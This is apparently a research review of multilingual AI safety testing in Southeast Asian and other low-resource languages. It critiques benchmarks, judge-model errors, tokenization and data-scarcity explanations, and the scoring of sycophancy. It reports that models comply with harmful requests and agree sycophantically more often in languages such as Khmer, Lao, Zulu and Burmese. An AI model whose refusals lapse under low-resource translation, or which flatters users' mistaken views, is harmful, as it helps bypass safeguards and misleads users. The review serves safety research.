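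The effect of a judge's errors is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the true share of harmful answers, *c* the share of them that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{measured harmful share} = c\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Tasawong and colleagues also tested chat models on their general requests, using Llama Guard 3 8B as the judge. By the same method as before, their results for answers imply that this judge catches about 73% of harmful answers in English, 63% in Thai and 44% in Burmese, with false alarm rates of 6% to 7%. If 30% of a model's answers were harmful in each language, the judge would flag 27% of its answers in English but 18% in Burmese, so the model would seem safer in Burmese.

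Among the chat models, Llama 3.1 70B gave safe answers to 90.9% of the English requests and to an average of 83.6% in the seven other languages. The rates were 98.9% in English and 98.4% in the other languages for GPT-4.1, and 94.8% and 95.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The true differences are probably larger, because the judge misses more harm in the regional languages. The averages also include Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, so they can hide a poor result in Burmese.

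Choi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the only judge and report no human check of its Khmer verdicts. If it missed harmful answers in Khmer, as Llama Guard does in Burmese, the real success rate would be higher than the measured 51.6%. If it flagged harmless answers, as Gemma 3 27B does, the real rate would be lower. Modest judging errors can't explain the gap between Qwen2.5's 24.4% in Thai and 62.7% in Khmer, but they could explain a gap of a few points between two languages.

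In ThaiSafetyBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro generally counted fewer answers as harmful than GPT-4.1 did, but the two judges ranked the 24 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.974. This agreement makes the ranking dependable, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges make, which would shift every model's rate of harmful answers.

Ukarapol and colleagues also trained a small classifier as a cheap substitute for GPT-4.1. It classified 84.4% of held-out answers correctly, but about 80% of the examples were safe, so labeling every answer safe would have been almost as accurate.

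### Poor translations and incoherent answers

A bad translation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. Aung and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks for Southeast Asia mostly left out Burmese or used machine-translated text. For three of the seven tasks in their own benchmark, they had native speakers redo existing Burmese translations because the quality was too low. If a translation makes the harmful part of a request unclear, a model may give a harmless answer to an unintended question and be counted as safe. It may also answer a harmful request that it would have recognised and refused if the wording had been clear.

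Translation software and language models can also confuse closely related languages. In the Cantonese part of the joint exercise, the machine translation needed heavy correction because the software kept mixing in Mandarin. The tested models also confused Cantonese and Malay with similar languages in their answers. Lao could easily be confused with Thai in the same way, since the two are close and Lao has far less text, but the exercise did not test it.

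Incoherent answers are harder to score. Vij and colleagues found them more often in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in languages with more text, and added a "not applicable" label for answers that were neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Without such a label, a model that barely knows Khmer could look safe in one study and unsafe in another, because tests count meaningless answers differently. Choi and colleagues count an answer as a successful attack only if it breaks a rule, so nonsense counts as safe. A test that counts refusals would record the same answer as a failure to refuse.

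Such errors do not explain the whole gap between languages. In the joint exercise, human evaluators also scored most languages slightly below English, within about 10% to 15% of the English results. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, their content did differ in more than 80% of cases.

### English norms and local harms

A model can fail a Thai or Khmer speaker in two ways. It may have learned in English to refuse a certain kind of request but not refuse it in Khmer, or it may never have learned that something is harmful in Cambodia. Only the first is a failure of transfer. Translated requests mainly test for that failure, while requests adapted to the local context test for both.

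In Choi and colleagues' results, local content seems to raise the success rate of requests by a similar amount in each language. Adapted requests succeeded more often than translated ones for every model in every language, by 9.3 points on average. The increase ranged from 7.9 points in Japanese to 11.8 in Thai. Khmer's average success rate was 22.5 points above Korean's with translated requests and 21.9 points above it with adapted ones, so whatever makes models less safe in Khmer than in Korean already affects translated requests.

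The increase does not measure missing local knowledge alone. GPT-4.1 also rated the adapted Thai requests as more plausible than the translated ones, 4.26 against 3.08 on a scale of 5, so models may have understood them better. It rated the adapted Khmer requests as having much more local detail than the adapted Thai requests, yet the success rate rose less in Khmer. The results also vary by subject. In Khmer, adaptation raised the success rate by 24.4 points for bias and hate but lowered it by 9.2 points for illegal activities. Each of these figures comes from only about 42 pairs of requests, because the 500 requests were spread over 12 categories.

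ThaiSafetyBench found a similar pattern. Just over half of its requests concern Thai matters, and these drew harmful answers more often than the general ones. The average rate of harmful answers was highest for what Ukarapol and colleagues call socio-cultural harm, which covers subjects such as border disputes, the monarchy and offences against Thai etiquette.

SEA-SafeguardBench separates language from local knowledge more cleanly, because its culturally specific requests appear in both English and the regional language. Guard models did fairly well on requests that native speakers wrote about festivals, landmarks and public figures, but much worse on a set about local taboos and customs. Compared with the general requests, their average score on that set was 36.4 points lower in English and 36.2 points lower in the regional languages. The size of the drop is misleading, because harmful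 requests are rarer in this set and random guessing would score about 22 on it instead of 58. But the drop is nearly the same in English, which tokenizers split very little, so tokenization can't be the reason guard models miss local harms.

The language itself lowered the guards' scores by 5.4 to 6.1 points on each of the three sets, whether the subject was general or local. This is the part of the loss that a theory of transfer has to explain. The figures are averages over seven languages and understate the loss in Burmese.

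Gaps in local knowledge seem to respond to a different remedy, since telling a model to respect local norms is of little use if it doesn't know them. When Tasawong and colleagues instructed three chat models to take the country's norms into account, Gemma-SEA-LION v4, which had extra training on regional text, scored 7.3 points higher in the regional languages. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.7 points lower, and GPT-4o scored 1.5 points lower.

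People also disagree about what the local norms are. Some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not, so the researchers added a "sensitive" label for such cases. Because the guards have only two labels, the researchers then had to count sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. The right verdict can also depend on local law. One request in the joint exercise was meant to test copyright violation with a poem by T. S. Eliot, but the copyright had already expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotators worked. Plain harms such as violent crime are better for studying transfer, because the right answer is much the same in every country.

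### Following instructions

Besides refusal, developers also train models mainly in English to follow instructions exactly, such as answering in a set number of paragraphs. The main regional test of this is part of *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025), a larger set of benchmarks. Native speakers translated IFEval, an English test whose instructions a program can check without a judge model. They removed instructions about capital letters and punctuation, which make no sense in scripts such as Thai and Burmese, and replaced some instructions about letters with instructions about numbers.

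The score also takes account of the language of the answer:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of instructions followed} \times \text{share of answers in the right language}$$

A model that follows 90% of the instructions but answers in English a fifth of the time would score 72%. This penalty makes sense for users, but it doesn't distinguish a model that understands a Thai instruction and replies in English from one that misunderstands it.

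Of the four languages, the original version of the tests included only Thai. In January 2026, AI Singapore added Burmese and a few tasks in Lao and Khmer to its *SEA-HELM* repository, which holds the current version. Lao and Khmer now have the instruction-following test and a conversation test.

In *SEA-HELM Audio* (2026), SEA-LION 4.5 27B scored 97.1% with typed instructions in English, 94.3% in Indonesian, 87.6% in Tamil and 84.8% in Malay. Many tokenizers split Tamil, another abugida, into far more pieces than Malay, yet the model did about equally well in both, differing by only three answers out of 105. If splitting were the main obstacle to following instructions, Tamil should have scored clearly lower than Malay.

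*SEA-LION-v4.8* compares models before and after further training, with the tokenizer unchanged. Training raised the larger model's overall SEA-HELM score across seven languages from 49.30 to 63.44, and the smaller model's from 46.06 to 51.57. The larger model made its largest gains in Tamil and Burmese, and instruction-following was among the abilities that improved. The overall score combines many tasks, so it doesn't measure how well the model follows Burmese instructions. The results show that training can bring large gains in a language that the tokenizer splits heavily, though the developers warn that it can't fully make up for the splitting.

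### False claims and invented facts

Several of these tests include misinformation, but they measure whether a model refuses to help spread false claims, which is narrower than honesty. In Choi and colleagues' category for false or misleading information, adaptation raised the success rate by 20.3 points in Thai and 5.4 points in Khmer. For ThaiSafetyBench, Ukarapol and colleagues turned false stories from Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center into requests. A model may fail these tests even if it can identify the claims as false.

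The joint exercise was testing safety, but it also found models inventing facts, which is a different problem. When asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's father, one model made up a film career for him, switched to English, and went on to write about an unrelated actress. Vij and colleagues found such inventions more often in Telugu, Farsi and Swahili than in languages with more text. Because they labeled each answer as a whole for safety, they give no rates of invention to compare across languages.

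It is also unclear how much of this is a failure of safety training. Developers train models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the information, and this behavior may not carry over to Telugu. But a model with a poor command of Telugu will produce false sentences even if the behavior does carry over. The sycophancy study by Shah and colleagues is more specific to safety training, since it tests whether a model agrees with a user's mistaken view.

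### The gap for Lao

Tasawong and colleagues wanted to cover more countries but found no Lao or Khmer annotators who met their requirements, which included passing an English test and a trial round of labelling. They had six annotators for Burmese and fifteen for Thai. Choi and colleagues did find Khmer experts, but they did not include Lao.

None of SEA-HELM's new tasks for Lao or Khmer tests safety. The five Lao tasks are sentiment, multiple-choice questions, translation, instruction-following and conversation. The three Khmer tasks are multiple-choice questions, instruction-following and conversation.

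Results from the neighbouring languages give little basis for estimating success rates in Lao. Thai is closely related to Lao but has far more text on the web. Khmer is closer to Lao in the amount of text, but it belongs to a different language family, and its success rates in Choi and colleagues' study range from 15.6% to 68.2% depending on the model.

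## The view that heavy splitting weakens the transfer of safety training

Models learn to refuse mostly from English examples, in which a word that signals harm, such as "poison", is often a single token. According to this view, a model needs a clear internal representation of a request to refuse it, and a word split into many small or rarely seen tokens produces a weaker one. Shah and colleagues argued for this view in June 2026, and Godwin Abuh Faruna had made a similar argument in March with the *LSR* benchmark for West African languages. Both found that models behave less safely in languages with little text, but neither showed that the tokens cause this. Shah and colleagues' main example, the Indian model Sarvam-M, also rests on a mistake about its tokenizer.

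### How splitting could weaken a refusal

A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in pretraining. The embedding for "poison" carries much of the word's meaning because the token appeared in many pretraining sentences about poison. When a Khmer word is split into a dozen bytes, no single embedding carries its meaning in this way. Each byte also occurs in thousands of unrelated words, so the model has to work out the meaning from the whole sequence. Larger pieces help only if they are common enough for the model to have learned what they mean.

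Safety training then teaches the model to refuse when a request produces a certain internal pattern, which it learns almost entirely from English. If a Khmer request produces a weaker version of that pattern, the model may not refuse and may answer as it would any other request. Shah and colleagues add that the model then falls back on its basic tendency to agree with the user. In Faruna's version, refusals are tied to English token sequences, so the model refuses unreliably or not at all in other languages.

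This account overlaps with the simpler explanation that models are trained on too little Khmer, since scarce text can cause both heavy splitting and weak safety. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If splitting itself matters, a model trained on equal amounts of two languages should be less safe in the one that is split more finely. Switching to a tokenizer that splits a language less should also make the model safer in that language.

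### Accuracy and fertility

The first step of the argument, that splitting weakens understanding, has some support from tests of general knowledge. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages on five subjects, including geography and international law. They could calculate fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for ten of the models. For each model and subject, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility across the languages.

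All 50 lines sloped downwards. The slope was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word went with a loss of 8 to 18.5 percentage points in accuracy. The smallest loss among all 50 was 0.2 points, for DeepSeek R1 on general facts.

Fifty slopes in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same 16 languages appear in every one. A single difference between those languages, such as how much text is available online in each, could tilt all 50 slopes the same way. Lundin and colleagues warn that their study can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of scarce data.

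Two of the models in their results, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, were trained from the same base model and split text in practically the same way, but R1 reasons before it answers. V3's average accuracy in the African languages was 34.4 points below its English accuracy, while R1's was 22.9 points below. R1's gap was therefore a third smaller with nearly the same tokens.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, found that higher fertility did not consistently go with worse text prediction, measured in bits per byte. In 31 languages that were in the models' training data, prediction was slightly worse, by 0.018 bits per byte, for each standard deviation increase in fertility. Over a larger set of 215 languages, 184 of them absent from the training data, higher fertility went with better prediction. Khmer and Lao fall between the languages in the training data and those absent from it, since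 most models have seen only a little text in them.

### Refusals in four West African languages

*LSR* tests refusal directly. Faruna gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests in each of four languages, along with matching requests in English. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers.

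Faruna didn't count tokens in any of these languages, so the results can't link the loss of refusals to splitting. All four languages also normally use the Latin alphabet and word spaces, so they are a poor guide to Khmer or Lao. Faruna notes that refusals held up best in Yoruba, which has the most text online, and worst in Igala, which has the least. Scarce data would explain this order at least as well as splitting would, and Faruna recommends safety training in more languages rather than a new tokenizer.

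The comparison with English also has problems. The English requests ask for harmful instructions outright, while the others present the same aim as folklore, historical drama or cultural documentation. Faruna writes that the model also refuses most English requests framed this way, but gives no figures. The marking program looked for English phrases such as "I can't" and counted very short answers as refusals, so a longer refusal in Yoruba would count as compliance. With 14 requests per language, one answer moves the rate by seven percentage points, more than the difference between Yoruba and Igbo.

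Faruna's summary measure is also inconsistent. Its formula gives the share of English refusals that a model loses in another language:

$$\text{RCD} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate in the language}}{\text{refusal rate in English}}$$

For Igala this comes to 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is 0.90 minus 0.35, and the published values for the other three languages are also plain differences.

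### Six models in 38 languages

Shah and colleagues tested far more languages and measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Each prompt states an opinion and invites the model to agree with it. In one example, a user who plans to evade taxes through an offshore company suggests that taxation is theft. Each prompt comes with two fixed answers, one that agrees with the user and one that refuses or disagrees.

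There are 150 prompts on each of 33 topics. Four topics are dangerous (such as illegal activities and drug use), 12 are controversial, and 17 are neutral (such as diet and entertainment). The prompts and answers were machine-translated from English into 37 other languages. Across all 38 languages, six models made a total of 1,128,600 choices.

The models wrote nothing themselves. Shah and colleagues calculated how probable each model found the two answers, using the average over their tokens:

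$$S(x,y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{N}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is one of the answers, and *N* is the number of tokens in that answer. The numerator is the answer's total log-probability, summed over its tokens. If the agreeing answer has the higher average log-probability per token, the choice counts as sycophantic. The sycophancy rate is the share of such choices.

The languages fall into three groups by how much text is available. The "high-resource" group has 19 languages and the "low-resource" group has 14, most of them South Asian. The "zero-shot" group, so called because its languages hardly appear in instruction training, consists of Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia.

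| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models have their highest rate in the zero-shot group, and the differences between groups are statistically significant for each. Shah and colleagues also report that fertility and sycophancy rise together in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. As in *The Token Tax*, scarce text could explain this, so their case that splitting is the cause depends mainly on the last two models.

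### The argument from Sarvam-M and Gemma 3

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M are about as safe in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but much less safe in the zero-shot group. Shah and colleagues say that both models have tokenizers built for Indian scripts, which split Hindi or Tamil lightly and Khmer or Lao heavily, and that sycophancy rises with the amount of splitting. They call this causal evidence.

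Sarvam-M has no such tokenizer. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*, the company made the model by further training Mistral Small, a general-purpose model. The company lists among its failed experiments an attempt to add tokens for Indian languages to the vocabulary. The model lost much of its knowledge, and extensive fine-tuning did not restore it.

Mistral Small's tokenizer is not especially good at Indian languages either. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* reports that Mistral Small 3.1 uses more tokens per word than Gemma 3, on average, across English and a range of Indian languages. Yet Sarvam-M has a lower sycophancy rate than Gemma 3 in the low-resource group, 19.5% against 26.9%.

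Sarvam AI translated about a third of its training examples into ten Indian languages, and it also trained the model on mathematics and instruction-following in these languages. By the company's own scores, this raised the quality of answers in Odia from 3.43 for Mistral Small to 7.82 for Sarvam-M, on a scale from 0 to 9, without adding new tokens.

Odia is also one of the five languages in Shah and colleagues' zero-shot group, although Sarvam-M was trained on it. A low rate for Sarvam-M in Odia alone would mean that training can protect a language with the old tokenizer, while a high rate would support the view that heavy splitting weakens the transfer of safety training. However, the published averages combine Odia with the other four languages.

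Gemma 3 has an efficient tokenizer for Indian languages, but Google also trained it on many of them, so its good results there could be due to either or both. Shah and colleagues are inconsistent about the cause. In their results, they call training data the decisive factor in both models' performance, but in their discussion they credit the tokenizers.

Khmer gives another reason to doubt this view. In Serval's counts, Llama 3's token premium for Khmer is three and a half times Gemma 3's. If splitting were the main cause, Llama should lose far more safety than Gemma in the zero-shot group, but its sycophancy rate rises by 11.1 points between the high-resource and zero-shot groups, slightly less than Gemma's 13.1. Sarvam-M fits the view better, since it uses Mistral's newer tokenizer, which has the highest Khmer count, and has the largest rise, 36.4 points. But Sarvam-M also had the most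 training aimed at other languages.

Shah and colleagues' plots of fertility against sycophancy lead to the same conclusion. They find a strong link in the general-purpose models but not in Gemma 3 or Sarvam-M, and they attribute this to custom vocabularies. But a model that splits Hindi lightly and Khmer heavily should show the link especially clearly, with low sycophancy in Hindi and high sycophancy in Khmer.

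### Agreement or lost preference

A model that chose between the two answers at random would have a sycophancy rate of 50%. A rise from a low rate towards 50% can therefore occur because the model no longer distinguishes between the answers, even if it doesn't favour the one that matches the user's view.

Qwen's results fit this reading. Suppose it chose at random on a share *q* of the zero-shot prompts and behaved on the rest as it does in high-resource languages. Its rate would be

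$$(1-q)\times 26.3\% + q\times 50\%$$

If *q* is about 80%, this gives the 45.2% that Shah and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 43% for Llama and about 55% for Gemma 3. It doesn't work for Aya, Mistral and Sarvam-M, whose rates are above 50%, though by less than eight points.

The results on dangerous topics are harder to attribute to chance. Several models agreed with the user on more than 70% of these prompts in zero-shot languages such as Khmer and Lao. With 600 such prompts in each language, random choices would almost always give a rate between 46% and 54%, so something made these models consistently favour the agreeing answer.

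Agreeing answers may score well because they echo the prompt, not because the model has a tendency to agree. In the published tax example, the agreeing answer begins with "Yes" and repeats the user's words about theft and smart people. Even a model with a poor grasp of Khmer can easily predict words repeated from the prompt. A test with agreeing answers that avoid the user's words would show how much the repetition affects the scores.

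The pattern across topics also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. Between the high-resource and zero-shot groups, Qwen's rate rises by 19.8 points on dangerous topics and by 18.2 points on neutral ones. In four of the other models, the two rises are also within four points of each other. Sarvam-M is the partial exception, with a rise of 40.9 points on dangerous topics and 34.6 on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection where it matters most. But when a user praises an all-meat diet, the alternative answer merely disagrees and doesn't refuse, so a failure to trigger refusals can't explain the rise on such prompts. A general loss of understanding or a fault in the scoring could.

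Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated yielding to pressure from not knowing the answer by first asking factual questions without pressure and then challenging the model's answers. They counted a model as truly sycophantic only if it gave up a correct answer. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini in six languages, none of them low-resource.

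On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen abandoned 64.3% of its correct answers under pressure in English but only 10.4% in Japanese, although it initially answered more questions correctly in English. Sycophancy is therefore not always lowest in the language with the most training. When the models changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right in about 40% to 45% of cases, and Pokharel and Agrawal compare the effect of pressure here to a coin flip. Shah and colleagues did not check whether their models understood the Khmer or Lao prompts, so the rates they report could also include many near-random responses.

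### How an average per token can reverse a preference

Shah and colleagues average over tokens so that a long answer isn't penalised for its length. But the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, so the choice of tokenizer can determine which answer wins.

A refusal and an agreeing answer might each have eight words, with one token per word. If each word has a log-probability of −2.5 in the refusal and −3 in the agreeing answer, the totals are −20 and −24, and the refusal is about 55 times as probable. If the tokenizer then splits one word of the agreeing answer into five pieces, the first piece is as hard to predict as the whole word was, but the other four are almost certain to follow, so their log-probabilities are close to 0.

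| Answer | Total log-probability | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −20 | 8 | −2.5 |
| Agreement, every word whole | −24 | 8 | −3.0 |
| Agreement, one word in five pieces | −24 | 12 | −2.0 |

The refusal has the higher average when every word is whole, but splitting one word into pieces gives the agreeing answer the higher average. The choice then counts as sycophantic, even though the probability the model assigns to each answer hasn't changed.

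A similar reversal happens with real models. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested whether small English models prefer the right verb form after a subject. For some verbs, the plural form ("admire") is one token and the singular form ("admires") is two. When they averaged over tokens, the two-token form always won after the early stages of training, whether or not it was correct.

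Adding up the log-probabilities has the opposite fault, since it favours shorter answers. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that averaging replaces this bias with one that depends on tokenization. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a third option, dividing the total by the answer's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Shah and colleagues could do this without running the models again, provided they kept the totals.

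Averaging can also favour refusal, making a model look safer than it is, if the refusals contain more of the heavily split words. The effect is usually small in English, where most words are one or two tokens, but it can be large in Khmer or Lao. The scoring is therefore least reliable in the languages where the study finds the highest rates. Shah and colleagues don't report how many tokens the two kinds of answer take in each language, so readers can't tell whether the bias favours agreement or refusal.

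An average per token can also hide a model's weakness in a language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard the same answers in 23 languages were for models to predict. It used totals because text in a less familiar language is harder to predict, but the tokenizer also splits it into more pieces, and the two effects cancel out in the average. The totals differed by a factor of up to 2.6 between languages, while the averages hardly differed.

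### Groups, spaces and scripts

Shah and colleagues' three groups don't separate scripts with word spaces from scripts without them. The zero-shot group includes Assamese and Odia, which have spaces. Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which don't, are all in the high-resource group, which has the lowest rates for five of the six models. The rise in the zero-shot group is therefore a finding about languages with little text and can't show whether missing spaces matter.

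Their measure of fertility has a related problem. Burmese, Khmer and Lao score high partly because they use few spaces, and they also have high sycophancy rates, which makes the link between fertility and sycophancy look stronger. Chinese and Japanese should have the opposite effect. A whole Chinese sentence may count as one word, which would give Chinese a very high fertility in a group with low sycophancy. The measure could therefore exaggerate the link or conceal part of it. Token premiums would avoid this problem.

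Shah and colleagues also used regression to test whether a language's family and script help predict its sycophancy rate. For Qwen, resource group alone explained 61.0% of the variation between languages (an R² of 0.610), and adding family and script raised this to 78.5%. Across all six models, the increase ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 percentage points. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that a language's structure matters as well as its resources.

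However, R² never falls when a regression gains predictors, and this one gains many. The 38 languages belong to 10 families and 18 scripts, and 13 of the scripts have only one language each, including Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese. A language alone in its script gets its own coefficient, so the regression matches its rate exactly, whatever the reason for that rate. Shah and colleagues report that the Khmer, Lao and Burmese scripts predict high sycophancy, but this means little more than that the models have high rates in these three languages.

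The usual remedy is adjusted R², which includes a penalty for each coefficient:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k}$$

Here *n* is the number of languages and *k* is the number of independent coefficients. Shah and colleagues don't report *k*, but it can be worked out from their list of languages. If every family and script is its own category, *k* is 3 with the resource group alone and 26 with everything included. For Qwen, adjusted R² then falls from 0.59 to 0.34. It also falls for every other model except Sarvam-M, where it rises from 0.70 to 0.71. On this evidence, family and script add almost no predictive power beyond the resource group.

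### What Shah and colleagues reply

Shah and colleagues chose fixed answers because models often write nonsense in languages such as Khmer, and a reader can't tell whether a garbled answer expresses agreement. This is an advantage, since other safety tests count incoherent answers in very different ways. They also say that their scores isolate a model's preference from its fluency, but the probability a model assigns to a Khmer sentence depends heavily on how well it knows Khmer. Poor understanding can therefore still affect the scores, even though the method removes garbled writing from the test.

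They also defend using small models, because commercial models usually don't provide the probabilities that the method needs, and because small open models are the ones that people with poor internet connections can run on their own devices. They accept that larger models may do better but expect the weakness to remain, because the tokenizer stays the same. The guard-model results for Burmese suggest that size can make up for much of the weakness, since Llama 3.1 70B did far better than the 8B version with the same tokens.

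Two volunteers per language, mostly graduate students whom the researchers knew, checked the translations. The two gave the same rating in 90.2% of cases on average, but this figure doesn't show how many Khmer or Lao sentences they found acceptable. Qualified Khmer and Lao annotators are hard to find, as Tasawong and colleagues discovered, so the translation quality in these two languages matters more than an average over 38 languages.

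### What remains of the argument

The evidence that models are less safe in the zero-shot group is stronger than the evidence for why. The pattern appears in six models from six developers, and the rates above 70% on dangerous topics are too high to result from random choice.

Zhou and colleagues found a related leniency by a different method. When they had models score the same answers in 23 languages, the models gave higher scores in languages with less text. One model, with the same cut-off for every language, accepted 23% of answers in the English safety test and 67% in the Ukrainian one. Leniency increased with the models' uncertainty, even when Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty without token probabilities. GPT-4.1 mini gave the safety examples their lowest scores in English, Korean and Japanese, so here too the lack of word spaces in Japanese didn't make the model lenient.

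Some evidence against the splitting view is weak as well. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, concludes that script coverage doesn't cause the differences in safety between them, because two tokenizers could represent every word. But the tokenizers came from IndicBERT and XLM-R, not from the chat models tested. A tokenizer can also represent every word and still split it into single bytes, so the check doesn't rule out heavy splitting.

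Its refusal counts are more relevant. Refusals were frequent in languages with little text, such as Odia and Punjabi, and Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the Punjabi requests. If splitting kept refusals from starting, these rates should have been low. But the model may have been refusing harmless requests it didn't understand, so the high rate doesn't show that it is safe in Punjabi. Weak understanding can lead to too many refusals as well as too few, which the proposed mechanism doesn't explain.

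Researchers who favour other explanations still take splitting seriously. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* attributes the weak transfer to a failed connection between recognising harm and refusing, but it says inefficient tokenization may have distorted its own internal measurements. Sarvam AI concluded from failed experiments that an efficient tokenizer has to be in place from the start of pretraining. Adding tokens to a finished model damaged it, and fitting it with another model's vocabulary gave no better results than ordinary fine-tuning. If the company is right, a model's poor performance with a newly fitted tokenizer isn't evidence that tokenization is unimportant, because the change itself may have caused it.

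## The view that the cause is too little text in the language

A model learns Khmer from the Khmer text in its pretraining data, and the web has little of it. According to this view, the model therefore understands Khmer requests poorly, and refusals learned in English can't carry over to requests it barely understands, whichever tokenizer it uses. Replacing the tokenizer without adding more Khmer text to the training data would do little to improve safety.

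In a June 2026 test of 23 languages, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of web text and 43.9% in languages with very little. Among the languages with very little text, the models did no worse overall in Burmese and Khmer, which lack word spaces, than in four languages that have them. This is evidence against missing spaces as a cause. It is weaker evidence against high token counts, because tokenizers also split Amharic heavily, and two of the three models did worst in Amharic, which has spaces.

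### Tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues sorted 30 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. High-resource languages made up more than 1% of the collection, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The researchers gave ChatGPT 15 harmful requests in each language. On average, about 11% of its answers were unsafe in the high-resource languages, compared with 55% in the low-resource languages, which included Burmese.

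They then had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

| Language | Web text | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | high | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Italian | high | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | medium | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Korean | medium | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Thai | medium | 18.1 | 5.1 |
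| Bengali | low | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Swahili | low | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Javanese | low | 8.6 | 11.4 |

The group averages follow the amount of text, but the ChatGPT figures for single languages do not. Thai has more web text than Swahili or Javanese, yet ChatGPT gave more than twice as many unsafe answers in Thai. Swahili and Javanese use the Latin alphabet in this test, while Thai and Bengali have their own scripts. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) reports a token premium of 5.89 for Bengali with ChatGPT's tokenizer, so these results would fit the view that heavy splitting is the cause.

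GPT-4's results make that reading less likely for Thai. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), GPT-4 had the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in this test. GPT-4 therefore received the Thai requests as the same tokens, but it gave fewer unsafe answers to them than to the Swahili or Javanese ones. OpenAI largely fixed the cause of ChatGPT's weakness in Thai, whatever it was, without changing the tokenizer.

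Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and labelled GPT-4's answers by hand. The model complied with 53.1% of the requests in Zulu and 43.1% in Scots Gaelic, compared with 10.4% in Thai, 2.7% in Chinese and 1.0% in English. Zulu and Scots Gaelic are both written in the Latin alphabet with spaces between words, so safety training can fail badly without an unfamiliar script or unspaced text. The researchers attribute the failures to a shortage of safety training in such languages, but add that their test shows how the safeguards fail but does not explain why.

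Scarce text doesn't always raise the rate of harmful answers, because a model may know too little of a language to give one. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's answers were unclear. It complied with 28.9% of all Hmong requests, but with 86% of those it answered clearly. Deng and colleagues found the same effect in Vicuna, an open model without specific safety training. Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 57.1% of requests in English and 23.5% in Bengali, where three quarters of its answers were invalid.

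### Llama 2 before and after safety training

The argument that the gap starts in pretraining comes mainly from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B in five high-resource languages and in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. Their harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{harmful answers} + \text{harmless answers}}$$

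| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on safety examples in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with feedback in all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. A gap appeared because safety training worked better in the high-resource languages. The researchers had translated the safety examples into all ten languages, so a shortage of those examples in Hausa or Urdu can't explain the gap. Safety training in a single low-resource language also brought little benefit.

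The reinforcement learning reward model failed similarly. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues tentatively conclude that the problem probably originates in pretraining, where the model was trained on too little text in the low-resource languages.

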